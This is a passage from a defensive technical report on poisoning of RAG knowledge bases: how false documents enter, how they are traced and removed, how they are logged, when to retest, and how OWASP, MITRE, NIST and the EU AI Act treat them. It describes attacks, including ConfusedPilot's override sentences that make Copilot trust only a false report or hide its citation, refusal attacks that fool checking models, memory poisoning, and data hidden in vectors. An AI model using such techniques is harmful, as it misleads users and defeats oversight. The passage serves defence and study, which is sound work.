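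The specification includes a quarantine for material fetched from outside. By default, other sessions cannot use the material until a steward has put it through the normal approval process, and the system deletes it after 30 days if no steward does. The session that fetched the material can still use it, so the quarantine protects later users but not the first. The published software did not yet include this feature.

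### What the ContextNest tests found

To test the danger of old versions, Sulpovar and colleagues wrote outdated copies of six documents, each contradicting the current version on five facts. They asked 30 questions about those facts and compared two ways of retrieving documents to answer them. One selected current documents by tag and type. The other was keyword search, which they ran with and without the old versions in its index.

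| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Selection by tag, current versions only | 97% (29 of 30) |
| Keyword search, old versions included | 93% (28 of 30) |
| Keyword search, current versions only | 90% (27 of 30) |

The best and worst methods differ by only two questions, which could easily be chance. Keyword search also did slightly worse after the researchers removed the old versions, so the totals do not show that removing them helps. However, one wrong answer does show the danger of keeping them. When asked which error format the company's software should use, the model confidently described the retired format because the search had found the archived standard.

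Selection by tag also had an advantage that ordinary users would not have. For a question about serious incidents, the selector used the tags "runbook" and "incident", which led to the right document. A customer types a question without tags, so some other part of the system would have to choose them. In an earlier test of ten questions with no outdated documents, keyword search got nine right and selection by tag got eight.

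Another experiment measured whether the same question always retrieves the same documents. Sulpovar and colleagues asked 50 questions 20 times each on a corpus of 1,060 invented documents. Keyword search and selection by tag returned the same documents every time, but the results from a vector search setup varied for 40 of the 50 questions. On average, two sets of results for the same question had an overlap of 0.61, measured as the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Each set had three documents, so two sets that differed by one document would score 0.5.

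The researchers rebuilt the vector index every five runs, adding the documents in a different order each time, and used a fast but less thorough search setting. An index that nobody rebuilds would probably vary less. Still, an approved policy could drop out of the results after routine maintenance, even if no document has changed. Owners should log what the system retrieves and repeat their most important test questions after each rebuild.

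### Citing a record that does not apply

A document fully approved for one purpose can still be the wrong authority for another. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested this by running five invented workplace decisions three times each, with 13 records that included policies, drafts, expired waivers and narrow exceptions. Salas gave the model, Phi-4, each record's status and instructed it to reject drafts, research notes and exceptions that did not apply.

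Ordinary RAG chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that did not govern the case. All six errors came from two decisions that no record governed. For a harmless change to a colour theme, the model cited an exception for internal tools and a standard for public branding. For a proposal involving biometric data, it cited a research note. The search found every record needed in the nine runs where a policy applied, and it was not the cause of the errors.

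A tester who scored only the actions would have given this system full marks, even though its citations show that it based a decision about biometric data on a research note with no authority. Admission checks can keep that note out of an index of official rules, but the exception and the branding standard may well belong there. The record for each should state which decisions the document covers, and a person or program still has to check whether it applies to each case.

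Salas also added a step in which the model first judged which records applied. When this step was always included, the model still cited an irrelevant exception in two of the 15 runs. It made no such errors in a version that included the step only when the model had marked a decision as consequential, partly because that version skipped the search altogether for the harmless theme change. Salas wrote all the cases, so the counts are weak evidence of how often this happens in a real company.

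### Signing embeddings

Most document controls apply only before the encoder turns a passage into a vector. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) examined seven vector storage products and found none with a built-in check that a stored vector is still the one the encoder produced. Wanger's main concern is theft. An insider can hide confidential data in the vectors while searches still work normally, as Help Net Security explains in *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines*. Someone with the same access could presumably also alter a vector to change which questions retrieve its passage.

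Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, creates a signed record for each vector. The record contains a hash of the passage, a hash of the vector, the encoder's name, the time and an identifier for the signing key. If someone changes the stored vector, its hash no longer matches. If someone changes "30 days" to "14 days" in the passage, the software reports a source mismatch. When a passage fails verification, Wanger advises removing it from the search results and indexing it again from the original document.

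The software makes these comparisons only when it receives the stored vector and passage along with the record. Checking only the signature is quicker but would miss both changes. A record for each vector also cannot show that someone has deleted a passage, but a list of all published documents, like ContextNest's checkpoints, could.

VectorPin protects a passage only after it is signed. Wanger acknowledges that it does not help if an attacker steals the key, controls the signing process or changes the document before the encoder reads it. A forged returns notice that comes in through the wiki would get a valid signature. VectorPin is therefore useful against someone with direct access to the index but offers almost no protection on the other write paths.

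### An insider, a supplier and an open wiki

Suppose the retailer's returns manager has reviewer rights and wants friends to get refunds after the deadline. The manager cannot approve their own edit, but can ask a junior colleague to make it, or make it from a second account, and then approve it. The false policy then has a genuine author, an approval and a current version number. ContextNest's threat model excludes a steward who approves misinformation and leaves that problem to the review process.

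The retailer can still limit the damage. Reviewer rights should cover only the returns folder, and changes that involve money should need a second approval from another department. Someone outside the returns team should also recheck a random sample of approved documents. The approval record will show whose other approvals to examine, although it will not prevent the fraud.

An attacker who takes over a supplier's account can send false product data that passes every check on origin. TriShieldRAG's formula would give that data the full provenance score if the supplier was on the curated list. The retailer can restrict what the feed covers, so that a supplier's documents never appear in answers about refunds or payments. It can also hold changes to safety limits or bank details until an employee confirms them by calling a phone number already on file.

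A false battery life figure would probably get past all of these controls. The assistant could at least tell customers that the figure comes from the supplier.

An open wiki is a problem because its value depends on letting many people edit it. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022), a study of 17 language editions of Wikipedia, describes a compromise. Software called FlaggedRevs holds edits by untrusted users in a queue and shows readers the last approved version until those edits are reviewed. A company could apply the same rule only to its assistant, so that staff still edit and read the newest wiki pages but the index takes in only approved versions.

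The review queue does not stop an attacker who has a trusted user's account. Most Wikipedia editions do not use FlaggedRevs, so a company that copies Wikipedia pages cannot assume anyone has reviewed them. The company can keep the pages in a separate index, or keep a dated copy and review the changes before each update.

### The cost in freshness and coverage

Strict admission rules leave more questions unanswered. Einarsson and colleagues asked the Icelandic service 287 questions, once using about 670 editor-approved articles and once using open web search. Five reviewers trained in European affairs then judged a large share of the answers.

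| | Approved articles | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations saying the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |

The flagging rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag the approved articles only for being out of date. The gap in coverage is clearer, but it partly reflects neglect, since the articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and nobody had updated them, while many of the questions were about a 2026 referendum. When the approved articles did cover a question, reviewers considered the answer publishable with minor edits 87% of the time, compared with 72% for web search. When the articles did not cover a question, the model's response usually indicated this, which is much better than a confident answer based on a bad source.

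Rules can also block good material. Salas wrote a rule to stop decisions when required documents were missing and tested it on 30 separately prepared sets of documents. The rule caught all 23 incomplete sets but also blocked all seven complete ones. Owners should test any automatic admission rule on genuine documents before relying on it.

If staff change 600 wiki pages a month and a person takes ten minutes to review each one, the reviews take 100 hours. Reviewers with that workload may start approving pages without reading them. If only 30 of those changes concern pay, refunds or safety, reviewing those 30 properly takes five hours. The other pages can go into a less trusted index that the assistant does not use for those subjects.

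Delaying a correction for review can also be dangerous. If an engineer lowers the safe pressure in a manual from 80 psi to 60 and approval takes two days, the assistant will keep giving the unsafe figure until then. The engineer should be able to withdraw the old passage at once, so that the assistant replies that it has no approved answer until a reviewer accepts the new passage. An attacker could misuse this ability to suppress a genuine document, so the system should notify the document's owner of every withdrawal.

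## Tracing and removing poisoned documents

Some false documents will get past any admission process, and the first sign may be a customer's complaint about a wrong answer. The owner then has to find the document that caused it, remove that document, and work out who else received the same answer. These steps depend on what the system recorded at the time.

### What to log

A corpus changes constantly, so the same question may retrieve different passages a week later. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) therefore has the system save the exact text that went into each prompt, along with the document identifiers and passage boundaries.

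| What to record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The question, as typed and as rewritten by software | Ask it again, and find other people who asked it |
| Each retrieved passage, with its text, document and version | See what the search returned, even if someone has since edited or deleted the source |
| Retrieval scores, and which passages reached the prompt | Tell a passage that merely ranked well from one the model received |
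| Versions of the model and system prompt, and their settings | Repeat the run under the same conditions |
| The full answer, its time, and whether it came from a cache | Count the wrong answers and find who received them |

These logs can expose private information. A question to a staff-policy assistant may reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a complaint about a manager. The retrieved text may come from a file that the person reading the log has no right to open, and it stays in the log after the owner deletes the file. Fewer people should therefore have access to the logs than to the assistant, and users' names should be in a separate table that investigators open only when they need to warn someone.

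Deleting logs early protects privacy but limits what an investigation can find. If the owner keeps logs for 30 days and a false document goes unnoticed for 60, the owner cannot count the wrong answers it caused in the first 30 days. A reasonable compromise is to delete the questions and answers after a few weeks but keep a list of which passage versions went into which prompts, and when. The owner could then estimate how many answers the document influenced, but would not know whom to warn.

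### Removing passages and answering again

The simplest way to trace a wrong answer is to remove one logged passage at a time and ask the question again. If the retailer's assistant stops saying "14 days" only when the notice about laptop returns is removed, the notice caused the answer. As in a planned test, investigators should repeat each run several times.

This test fails if there are two false notices, since removing either one leaves the other in place. Giving the model each passage alone would expose both, but would miss passages that mislead only in combination, like the pairs in *InceptionRAG*. Trying every combination of ten passages would take 1,024 runs.

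*TracLLM* (2025) reports that, on long inputs, existing attribution methods such as Shapley values (which average a passage's effect over many combinations of passages) are either less accurate or need a lot of computation. *AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, so like RevPRAG it needs access to the model's internals.

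Cui and Liu also trace answers to particular words. Their system masks a suspected phrase and reruns the query with the rest of the passage intact. This is useful when a long passage is accurate except for one sentence. Deleting the whole passage loses accurate information, but leaving part of the false text may let the attack work again after the system re-splits the document. On a wiki, the owner can often avoid this choice by restoring the last approved version of the page.

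### Tracing from a reported answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, automated the search with a system called RAGForensics. Given a question and the wrong answer a user reported, the system retrieves the top k passages and uses a language model to judge whether each one is meant to produce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the passages that are, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until k passages pass.

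RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of poisoned texts and flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones in tests on three question sets, against two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack using hidden instructions. The tests used 50 wrong answers for each combination of question set and attack, with five poisoned texts per question. Error rates stayed below 5% against an adaptive attacker who either added a claim that the poisoned text supported the correct answer or inserted the correct answer itself.

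*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned texts. The researchers think instructions in those texts misled the model doing the checking. After they removed everything RAGForensics had flagged, the refusal attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five question sets.

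RAGOrigin first determines how many search results to examine. It divides the ranked passages into blocks of k, answers the question from each block in turn, and stops when half of the blocks tried do not give the wrong answer. With k at 5, if the first block gives the wrong answer and the second does not, RAGOrigin examines ten passages. If the first three blocks give it and the next three do not, it examines 30. Looking past the top k matters because a poisoned passage in sixth place moves into the top five when the owner removes poisoned passages above it.

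RAGOrigin then gives each passage u a responsibility score:

RS(u) = [ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)] / 3

ES measures how similar the passage is to the question. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and question. The software puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then splits the passages into two groups by average score and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

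The main tests covered nine attacks, with 100 wrong answers for each attack on each question set. RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of poisoned texts and flagged at most 3% of clean ones. Removing the flagged texts cut every attack's success rate to 1% or less. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

The researchers also tried three adaptive attacks. They added genuine text to the poison, combined poison for two questions in one text, or added a string optimised to lower two of the three scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found essentially all the poison and flagged at most 4% of clean texts. These results are encouraging, but the same people designed both the attacks and the defence. The main tests also used five poisoned texts per question, so error rates may differ for an owner facing a single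 well-written document.

Another drawback of sorting passages into two groups is that it nearly always produces a suspicious group, even when nothing is poisoned, so investigators must first establish that a document caused the error. Zhang, Xin and colleagues ask the model the question without any documents and attribute the error to the model if it gives the same wrong answer. This test correctly identified 97% of errors that had occurred without poisoning, but it could clear a poisoned document if the model would have given that answer anyway. RAGForensics instead removes the flagged passages and asks again. If the error remains, those passages probably did not cause it.

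Neither system establishes whether anyone acted deliberately, so both would probably flag the retailer's old 60-day policy if the assistant quoted it. They can also flag a correct document if someone dishonestly reports a correct answer as wrong. For example, a competitor could report accurate praise of a laptop as an error to get the review behind it removed. Zhang, Xin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend having a person check the result before removing any document.

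### Tracing before anyone complains

TRACE, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, needs no reported answer. It examines the retrieved passages before the model responds and looks for words that strongly influence the model in several of them. For each token xᵢ in a passage x, it calculates

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖,

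where y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient ∇ measures how much a small change in that token's vector would change the probability of the phrase.

TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. If a phrase occurs in enough passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if the same words are again influential across several passages. Those words often include the attacker's target answer, which the owner can then search for in the rest of the corpus.

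Chen, Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on three question sets, using only PoisonedRAG. With five poisoned passages out of five and a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions, averaged over three models. The results were much worse under other conditions:

| Passages retrieved | Poisoned passages in an attack | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean questions |
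|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 58% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 85% |
| 5 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 13% |

Retrieving more passages gives ordinary words more chances to recur, so an owner who raises k without resetting the thresholds would get false alarms on most clean questions. Agreement among genuine passages can also trigger a false alarm. On 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Looser thresholds raised detection of a single poisoned passage to 68%, but the study does not report the false-alarm rate for that test.

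In a direct comparison, TRACE took about 1 to 9 seconds per question and RAGForensics took 5 to 17, depending on the model. TRACE detected at least as many attacks, but the comparison used TRACE's more sensitive setting and did not count false alarms. It also ran RAGForensics on much smaller models than its designers had used.

The researchers did not test TRACE against an adaptive attacker, who could plant only one document or word the false answer differently each time. TRACE also needs the model's gradients, which rules out most commercial models. The researchers recommend using it as a first screen and following up its alarms with further checks. For tracing a reported wrong answer, RAGOrigin has the best published evidence of the three, and it works with a closed model.

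### ConfusedPilot and the effect of deletion

An attacker may delete a poisoned document before anyone investigates. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on Copilot for Microsoft 365 in *ConfusedPilot*. They played an ordinary employee at a fictional clothing company who saves a false sales report to a shared drive.

With no added instructions in the false report, Copilot presented both the true and the false figures, with a link to each report, so a manager would probably have noticed the conflict. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the report overrode all others, Copilot used only the false report. Another added sentence stopped Copilot from citing the report, and a third made it refuse to answer questions on the subject. An investigation that relies on the citations users saw could therefore miss the document, so the log should record everything in the prompt.

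The researchers then removed material and kept asking the same question until the answer changed.

| What they removed | How long it still affected Copilot's answers |
|---|---|
| The whole false document | 42 seconds |
| The false text, leaving the document in place | 74 seconds |
| A whole genuine document | 164 seconds |
| Text from a genuine document | 183 seconds |

During this time, an answer could include a link to a document that no longer existed, though an attacker would be lucky if a manager asked the right question within 42 seconds. The paper reports no fix by Microsoft, and its timings date from 2024. A company can get current figures by timing the deletion check at the end of its own penetration test. Deletion worked less well in the astronomy chatbot that Trail of Bits audited, which kept discussions after they were deleted at the source.

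A false claim can outlast the poisoned document it came from if someone copies it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe a manager who uses Copilot's wrong answer in a new report and shares it. The attacker then deletes the poisoned document. Copilot can now retrieve the claim from a report with an honest author, and an investigator who traces the next wrong answer will find that report first.

### Recovery in order

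Staff who find a false document naturally want to delete it at once, but this can destroy the evidence. Without the document, investigators cannot replay the answer, compare its wording with other files or see which account uploaded it. They should first save a read-only copy with its metadata and access history, somewhere the retriever cannot reach. This takes minutes, and if the document could cause serious harm in that time, they can block it from search results first. The recovery can then proceed in this order:

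1. Quarantine the document, so that it stays in storage but the assistant cannot retrieve it. If the source system still holds it, block it there too, or the next synchronisation may bring it back.
2. Search for related documents from the same account, supplier or upload batch, and for the same false value anywhere in the corpus. Include documents that staff wrote after the first wrong answer.
3. Remove every affected passage from the indexes, or rebuild them from checked sources. In a graph-based system, rebuild the links and group summaries as well, because they may contain the claim without the original wording.
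4. Clear cached answers, saved summaries and agents' memory.
5. Ask the affected questions again, in several wordings, and check both the answers and the retrieved passages.
6. Tell the people who relied on the wrong answers.

Clearing the caches before quarantining the poisoned documents would be pointless, because the next question could fill them with the same wrong answer. Agents' memory is easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory to influence its later searches and actions. An agent could also save a false claim from an ordinary document, and the claim would stay in its memory after the document was removed.

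Warning the people who received false answers is the last step, but it should sometimes come first. If the assistant has given staff a false procedure for changing where their salary is paid, the company should warn them within the hour, even if it has not yet found the poisoned document.

Finding derived documents is the hardest part, since an employee may have rephrased the claim or put it in a slide. Investigators can use the logs to find who received the wrong answer, then ask those people whether they reused it. A company can also have the assistant attach an answer number to any text that users export, so that investigators can search for it later. Staff should correct a derived document if the rest of it is sound, and tell its author why.

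### Measuring exposure

Suppose a false notice giving 14 days for laptop returns enters the retailer's index on a Monday morning. The times and counts are invented.

| Time | Event | Wrong answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The notice enters the index | 0 |
| Thursday 15:00 | A customer complains and staff confirm the error | 84 |
| Thursday 15:30 | Staff quarantine the notice | 85 |
| Thursday 17:00 | Staff clear the cached answers | 88 |
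| Friday 11:00 | Staff correct a help page that a colleague had based on a wrong answer | 96 |

Detection took 78 hours. Removal took another 20 hours, measured from detection until the assistant could no longer give the false period. If the retailer had stopped counting when it quarantined the notice, it would have reported a removal time of 30 minutes and missed 11 wrong answers.

In this case, faster detection would have helped more than faster removal. Before the complaint, the assistant gave about 1.1 wrong answers an hour, so noticing the problem a day earlier would have prevented about 26. Removing every copy as soon as the customer complained would have prevented 12.

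To count the affected answers, the retailer should search the logs both for prompts that contained the notice and for answers that contain "14 days" or "two weeks". The prompt search alone would miss answers based on the help page and perhaps those from the cache. It would also include answers that mentioned the 14 days without endorsing them.

The number of answers is only a rough guide to harm. One customer may have asked three times out of curiosity, while another may have given up on returning a faulty laptop on day 20. The retailer could write to the customers it can identify and extend the deadline for anyone who bought a laptop in the weeks before the error. It could also post a correction where customers used the assistant, to reach those who asked without logging in.

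## Responsibility, retesting and official requirements

A penetration test may show that any employee can change the assistant's answers about salary payments. Someone other than the testers then has to decide whether the assistant goes live, what must change first and which remaining risks the company will accept. The company should name that person before the test, because it is harder to argue for a delay once the results put the launch date at risk.

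### Who owns the corpus and the risk

Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, describes a customer-support agent that may retrieve a superseded policy, use a memory fragment from another team and skip an approval step. The model may have behaved exactly as instructed, so replacing it would fix nothing. The failures also belong to different people. At the retailer, the responsibilities could look like this:

| Role | Who might hold it | What they decide |
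|---|---|---|
| Corpus owner | Head of customer service | Which sources the assistant may use, and for which subjects |
| Source owner | Returns manager for the returns folder, a purchasing manager for each supplier feed | Who may edit the source, whether its content is correct, and when to withdraw it |
| Index operator | IT team | How the software splits, indexes and retrieves documents |
| Risk owner | Director whose budget pays for wrong refunds | Whether to accept the risk that remains after the fixes |
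| Tester | Security team or outside firm | What the test has to cover and how serious each finding is |

The risk owner should be the person whose department bears the loss, rather than the head of the AI team, who gains from a launch but doesn't pay any resulting refunds. If the harm would fall on people outside the organisation, the risk owner should be someone with a duty towards them, such as the chief pharmacist in a hospital.

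Whoever accepts a risk should sign a record stating when the acceptance ends. For example, the retailer's director might accept for 30 days the risk that any employee can edit the page on salary payments, while IT restricts the editing rights. The record should also list the changes that would end the acceptance early, such as connecting the assistant to the payroll system.

At least one person who is not responsible for the launch date should be able to stop a release without anyone else's approval. Restarting it should require the risk owner's agreement and a successful retest of whatever failed. Stopping is then easier than restarting, which makes sense when a mistaken stop delays the release by a few hours and a mistaken release could cost someone a month's pay.

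The operator on duty could stop only part of the assistant by disconnecting one source, blocking one subject, or having it show documents without writing an answer.

### How harm sets the acceptable failure rate

A hypothetical hospital has one assistant that answers questions about both the canteen menu and drug doses. The same attack success rate could be tolerable for the menu and far too high for the doses. A rough estimate of the people misled in a year is

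A · s · n,

where A is the number of false documents that attackers submit, s is the success rate through the real write path, and n is the number of people who act on each false answer before staff remove it. Suppose A is 2, n is 50 and s is 30%, as in the staff-policy example. The estimate is 2 × 0.30 × 50 = 30 people a year.

Thirty people who expect lasagne and find soup lose very little, but thirty wrong doses could kill someone. If the hospital will accept at most one wrong dose from this cause in 100 years, or 0.01 a year, the success rate can be no higher than 0.01 / (2 × 50) = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

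No realistic test could establish a rate that low. Even if no attack succeeded, the testers would need about 30,000 independent questions to put the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at one in 10,000. Removing false documents sooner would help, but if n fell from 50 to 5, the hospital would still need about 3,000 questions. A and n are also guesses, and attackers can change their methods after the test.

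For doses, the hospital should therefore change the design instead of looking for a better score. The assistant could display the approved entry from the drug database word for word, so the model writes no doses itself. An attacker would then have to alter the database or make the assistant display the wrong entry, and testers can concentrate on those two routes.

The owner should write the release rules before seeing any results. These thresholds are examples:

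| Subject | Condition for release | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Canteen menu | Success rate below 30%, including the margin of error | Release with a link to the official menu, and fix the problem in the next update |
| Changing the account that receives a salary | No false procedure endorsed in any test | Block the subject until a retest succeeds |
| Drug dose | The model writes no doses, and no test displays a wrong entry | Keep the feature off and inform the chief pharmacist |

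The salary rule allows no failures because an attacker who finds one question that works can keep using it. In an average over 100 questions, one such question among 99 harmless ones would be easy to miss.

The owner should sort questions by the harm a wrong answer could cause, regardless of which document the answer comes from. A canteen menu that wrongly lists a dish as nut-free could kill someone, so questions about allergens need the same treatment as questions about doses.

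### Which changes call for a retest

A test result describes one configuration of the system. The table gives a retesting rule for each change that could make it unreliable.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test before release |
|---|---|---|
| New source | It opens a write path and adds passages that compete in every search | The whole route from submission to answer, plus ordinary questions on the subjects it covers |
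| New embedding model | Every similarity score changes | Retrieval and answers on a rebuilt index, and the thresholds of any filters |
| New splitting rule | A false claim may now share a passage with the words that get it retrieved | Retrieval and answers, with both short and long test documents |
| New retriever, re-ranker or value of k | Different passages reach the model | Retrieval and answers |
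| New language model | It may believe different claims or refuse more often | Answers to the saved prompts, and the full search if the model writes its own queries |
| New system prompt | It may change how the model treats conflicting evidence | Answers on both the poisoned and the clean corpus |

Even changes meant to improve safety need testing because they can backfire, as the careful prompt did in Dahal and Xiong's experiments.

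Some retests require less work if the testers have saved records. If only the model changes, and it plays no part in the search, the testers can give the new model the prompts from the last test without resubmitting any documents.

Testing before each change goes live avoids the delay of testing on a schedule. With a test every three months, a change made at a random time would go untested for about 45 days on average. But testing each change works only if somebody reports it, and nobody files a change request when a wiki doubles in size, a folder's permissions gradually loosen, or a model's supplier updates it under the same name.

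New attacks can also make a result out of date even if the system hasn't changed. NIST warns that evaluations measure vulnerability only at one moment and recommends continuing them after deployment. Its advice is about attacks through the user's prompt, but it says the same kinds of protection can help against attacks through retrieved content.

Trusted sources need repeat tests too. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the "rug pull". In this attack, someone publishes a legitimate AI component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. MITRE notes that components often get the most scrutiny when a company first considers them. The entry covers software and AI components, but a supplier's document feed could also become malicious after a company has adopted it.

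Owners therefore need both kinds of test. They could reasonably start by testing a short set of high-risk questions before every change, and running a full penetration test once a year or whenever a new write path opens. The hospital might run the full test every three months for subjects where a wrong answer could injure a patient. Where possible, owners should also keep a hosted model on a fixed version, so that the supplier cannot change it without notice.

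### Official advice on corpora and on training data

Much of the official advice on poisoning concerns training data, so a company could follow it and still leave its corpus exposed. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers data for pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding, and mentions RAG only as a way to reduce invented answers. It also recommends storing information from users in a vector database, so that developers can adjust it without retraining the model. That makes corrections easier, but it also means users could add poisoned text to the database.

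In its entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, OWASP recommends regularly checking the knowledge base for hidden code and poisoning, accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. A corpus that includes a help-desk queue cannot meet the recommendation on sources, because anyone can write to the help desk.

The current OWASP list dates from August 2026 and draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion, according to OWASP (2026). SC Media reports that data and model poisoning ranks fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. The security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the scope of the vector entry has not changed.

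Ninth place is weak evidence that corpus poisoning is rare. Invicti also reports that misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the experts' vote. A company might well have recorded a wrong answer as misinformation if it never traced the answer to a planted document.

MITRE lists RAG poisoning separately from the poisoning of training data. It also describes the steps around the attack, which testers can use as a checklist. An attacker may learn which sources a system indexes from its public documentation or by asking it questions. In "false RAG entry injection", the attacker hides text that looks like a separate document inside an ordinary one. Monitoring tools may miss the false document, and staff cannot delete it directly. Trail of Bits found that a similar forgery, of an official discussion, was possible in the astronomy chatbot.

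MITRE rates the evidence for RAG poisoning as "Demonstrated". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines this as success in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, while "Realized" means that an attacker used the technique in a real incident. Real attacks may still have gone unreported, since victims could have taken the results for honest mistakes.

NIST places knowledge-base poisoning under indirect prompt injection, apart from its entries on training data. A contract that requires protection against "data poisoning" in NIST's sense may therefore not cover the corpus, so it should name the corpus explicitly. NIST also acknowledges that current defences do not stop every technique. It suggests that designers assume some attacks will succeed and limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions.

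In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems. Its advice to record where data came from, check it with hashes and signatures, and restrict access applies equally well to a RAG corpus, but its detailed discussion of poisoning is mostly about large training sets collected from the web.

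ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its responsibilities and the quality and origin of its data. An organisation can have its management system certified, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the certifications that Anthropic publishes. A model supplier's certificate does not cover its customers' corpora.

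All of this is voluntary for a private company unless a contract or a regulator makes it compulsory. US federal agencies, however, have to use NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that would adapt the catalogue to AI systems, including generative assistants.

### Does Article 15 of the EU AI Act cover a corpus?

The EU AI Act is binding law, but Article 15 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The retailer's returns assistant is not high-risk, but a system that filters job applications generally is, so OWASP's hypothetical CV with hidden white text is a useful test case.

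Article 15 requires protection, where appropriate, against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set", which it calls data poisoning. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. A CV that the system only retrieves is not used to fit parameters, so the wording on data poisoning does not cover it. That wording would apply if the company later trained its encoder on the same CVs.

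The same list includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act defines input data as data that a system is given or acquires directly, and on which it bases its output. A retrieved CV seems to fit this definition.

There are two arguments against that reading. First, the Act calls these inputs "adversarial examples or model evasion", terms that usually describe small changes designed to fool a classifier. Second, a model that repeats a plain false statement from a document has, in a sense, made no mistake, because it reported its evidence correctly.

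A broader sentence in Article 15 provides a stronger basis, since it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The applicant is authorised to submit a CV, but not to use it to control the recommendation. Article 15 is therefore better read as covering a poisoned corpus when an outsider attacks it, even though its wording on data poisoning does not cover this case.

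Poisoning by an employee is a harder case, because an employee may not be a third party. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. This requirement could cover some false documents from staff, whether deliberate or accidental.

The main duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and supplies or uses it under its own name. An employer that buys the system is a deployer and must make sure the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. The deployer's duty includes nothing specific about attacks, so an employer that controls the corpus should settle in its contract who tests it.

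The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date from which most high-risk duties would apply, including those in Article 15. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their system. The Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they do not make those providers responsible for a customer's corpus.

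### What cloud platforms log and cannot prove

Most owners depend partly on their cloud platform to show which documents influenced an answer. Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's AWS Bedrock as of May 2026. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure service, reasoning that it mostly repackages OpenAI's models.

All four platforms offer tools that record retrieved sources and link answers to them. AWS, for example, returns the address of each source document with the retrieved text. Ansari rates such logging as currently deployable, which means that a commercial version exists but does not mean that it would satisfy an auditor. Ansari also assessed how well logging protects against six relevant combinations of an attacker's role and ability, rating the protection partial in four and inadequate in two.

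None of the four platforms provides cryptographic proof of where the documents in a corpus came from. The model generates the citations, so a link beside an answer does not prove that the answer came from the linked document. MITRE lists manipulating citations as an attack technique, and the *ConfusedPilot* attack could suppress a citation.

| What an investigator wants to know | What the platform's record can offer |
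|---|---|
| Which documents did the search return? | A list, if the owner uses the platform's own retrieval tools and keeps the output |
| Did the answer rely on the cited document? | The model's own attribution, which may be wrong |
| Was this the approved version? | No proof, unless the owner adds version and approval records |
| Has anyone changed the corpus or the log since? | No cryptographic proof |

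Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' reasoning or tool calls, which lets the platform detect changes when an application sends that material back. These signatures do not show that a retrieved document was genuine.

The owner also has to check which logs are turned on and how long they are kept. According to Ansari, Google's data access logs have to be turned on separately from its administrative logs. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers can arrange for it to keep none. OpenAI uses those logs to detect misuse, so an owner who wants to trace false documents has to keep separate records.

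Sure proposes recording the query, the document versions, and the identity of the user or agent for each retrieval, along with the decision to allow, deny or redact access and the reason for it. The owner would still have to store these records where the people who run the index cannot change them.

A penetration test can check the logs as well as the answers. The testers ask the target question, replace one test document with a second version, and ask the question again. They then give the logs to a colleague who doesn't know what they did. If the colleague cannot tell which version produced which answer, the company could not do so after a real attack either.
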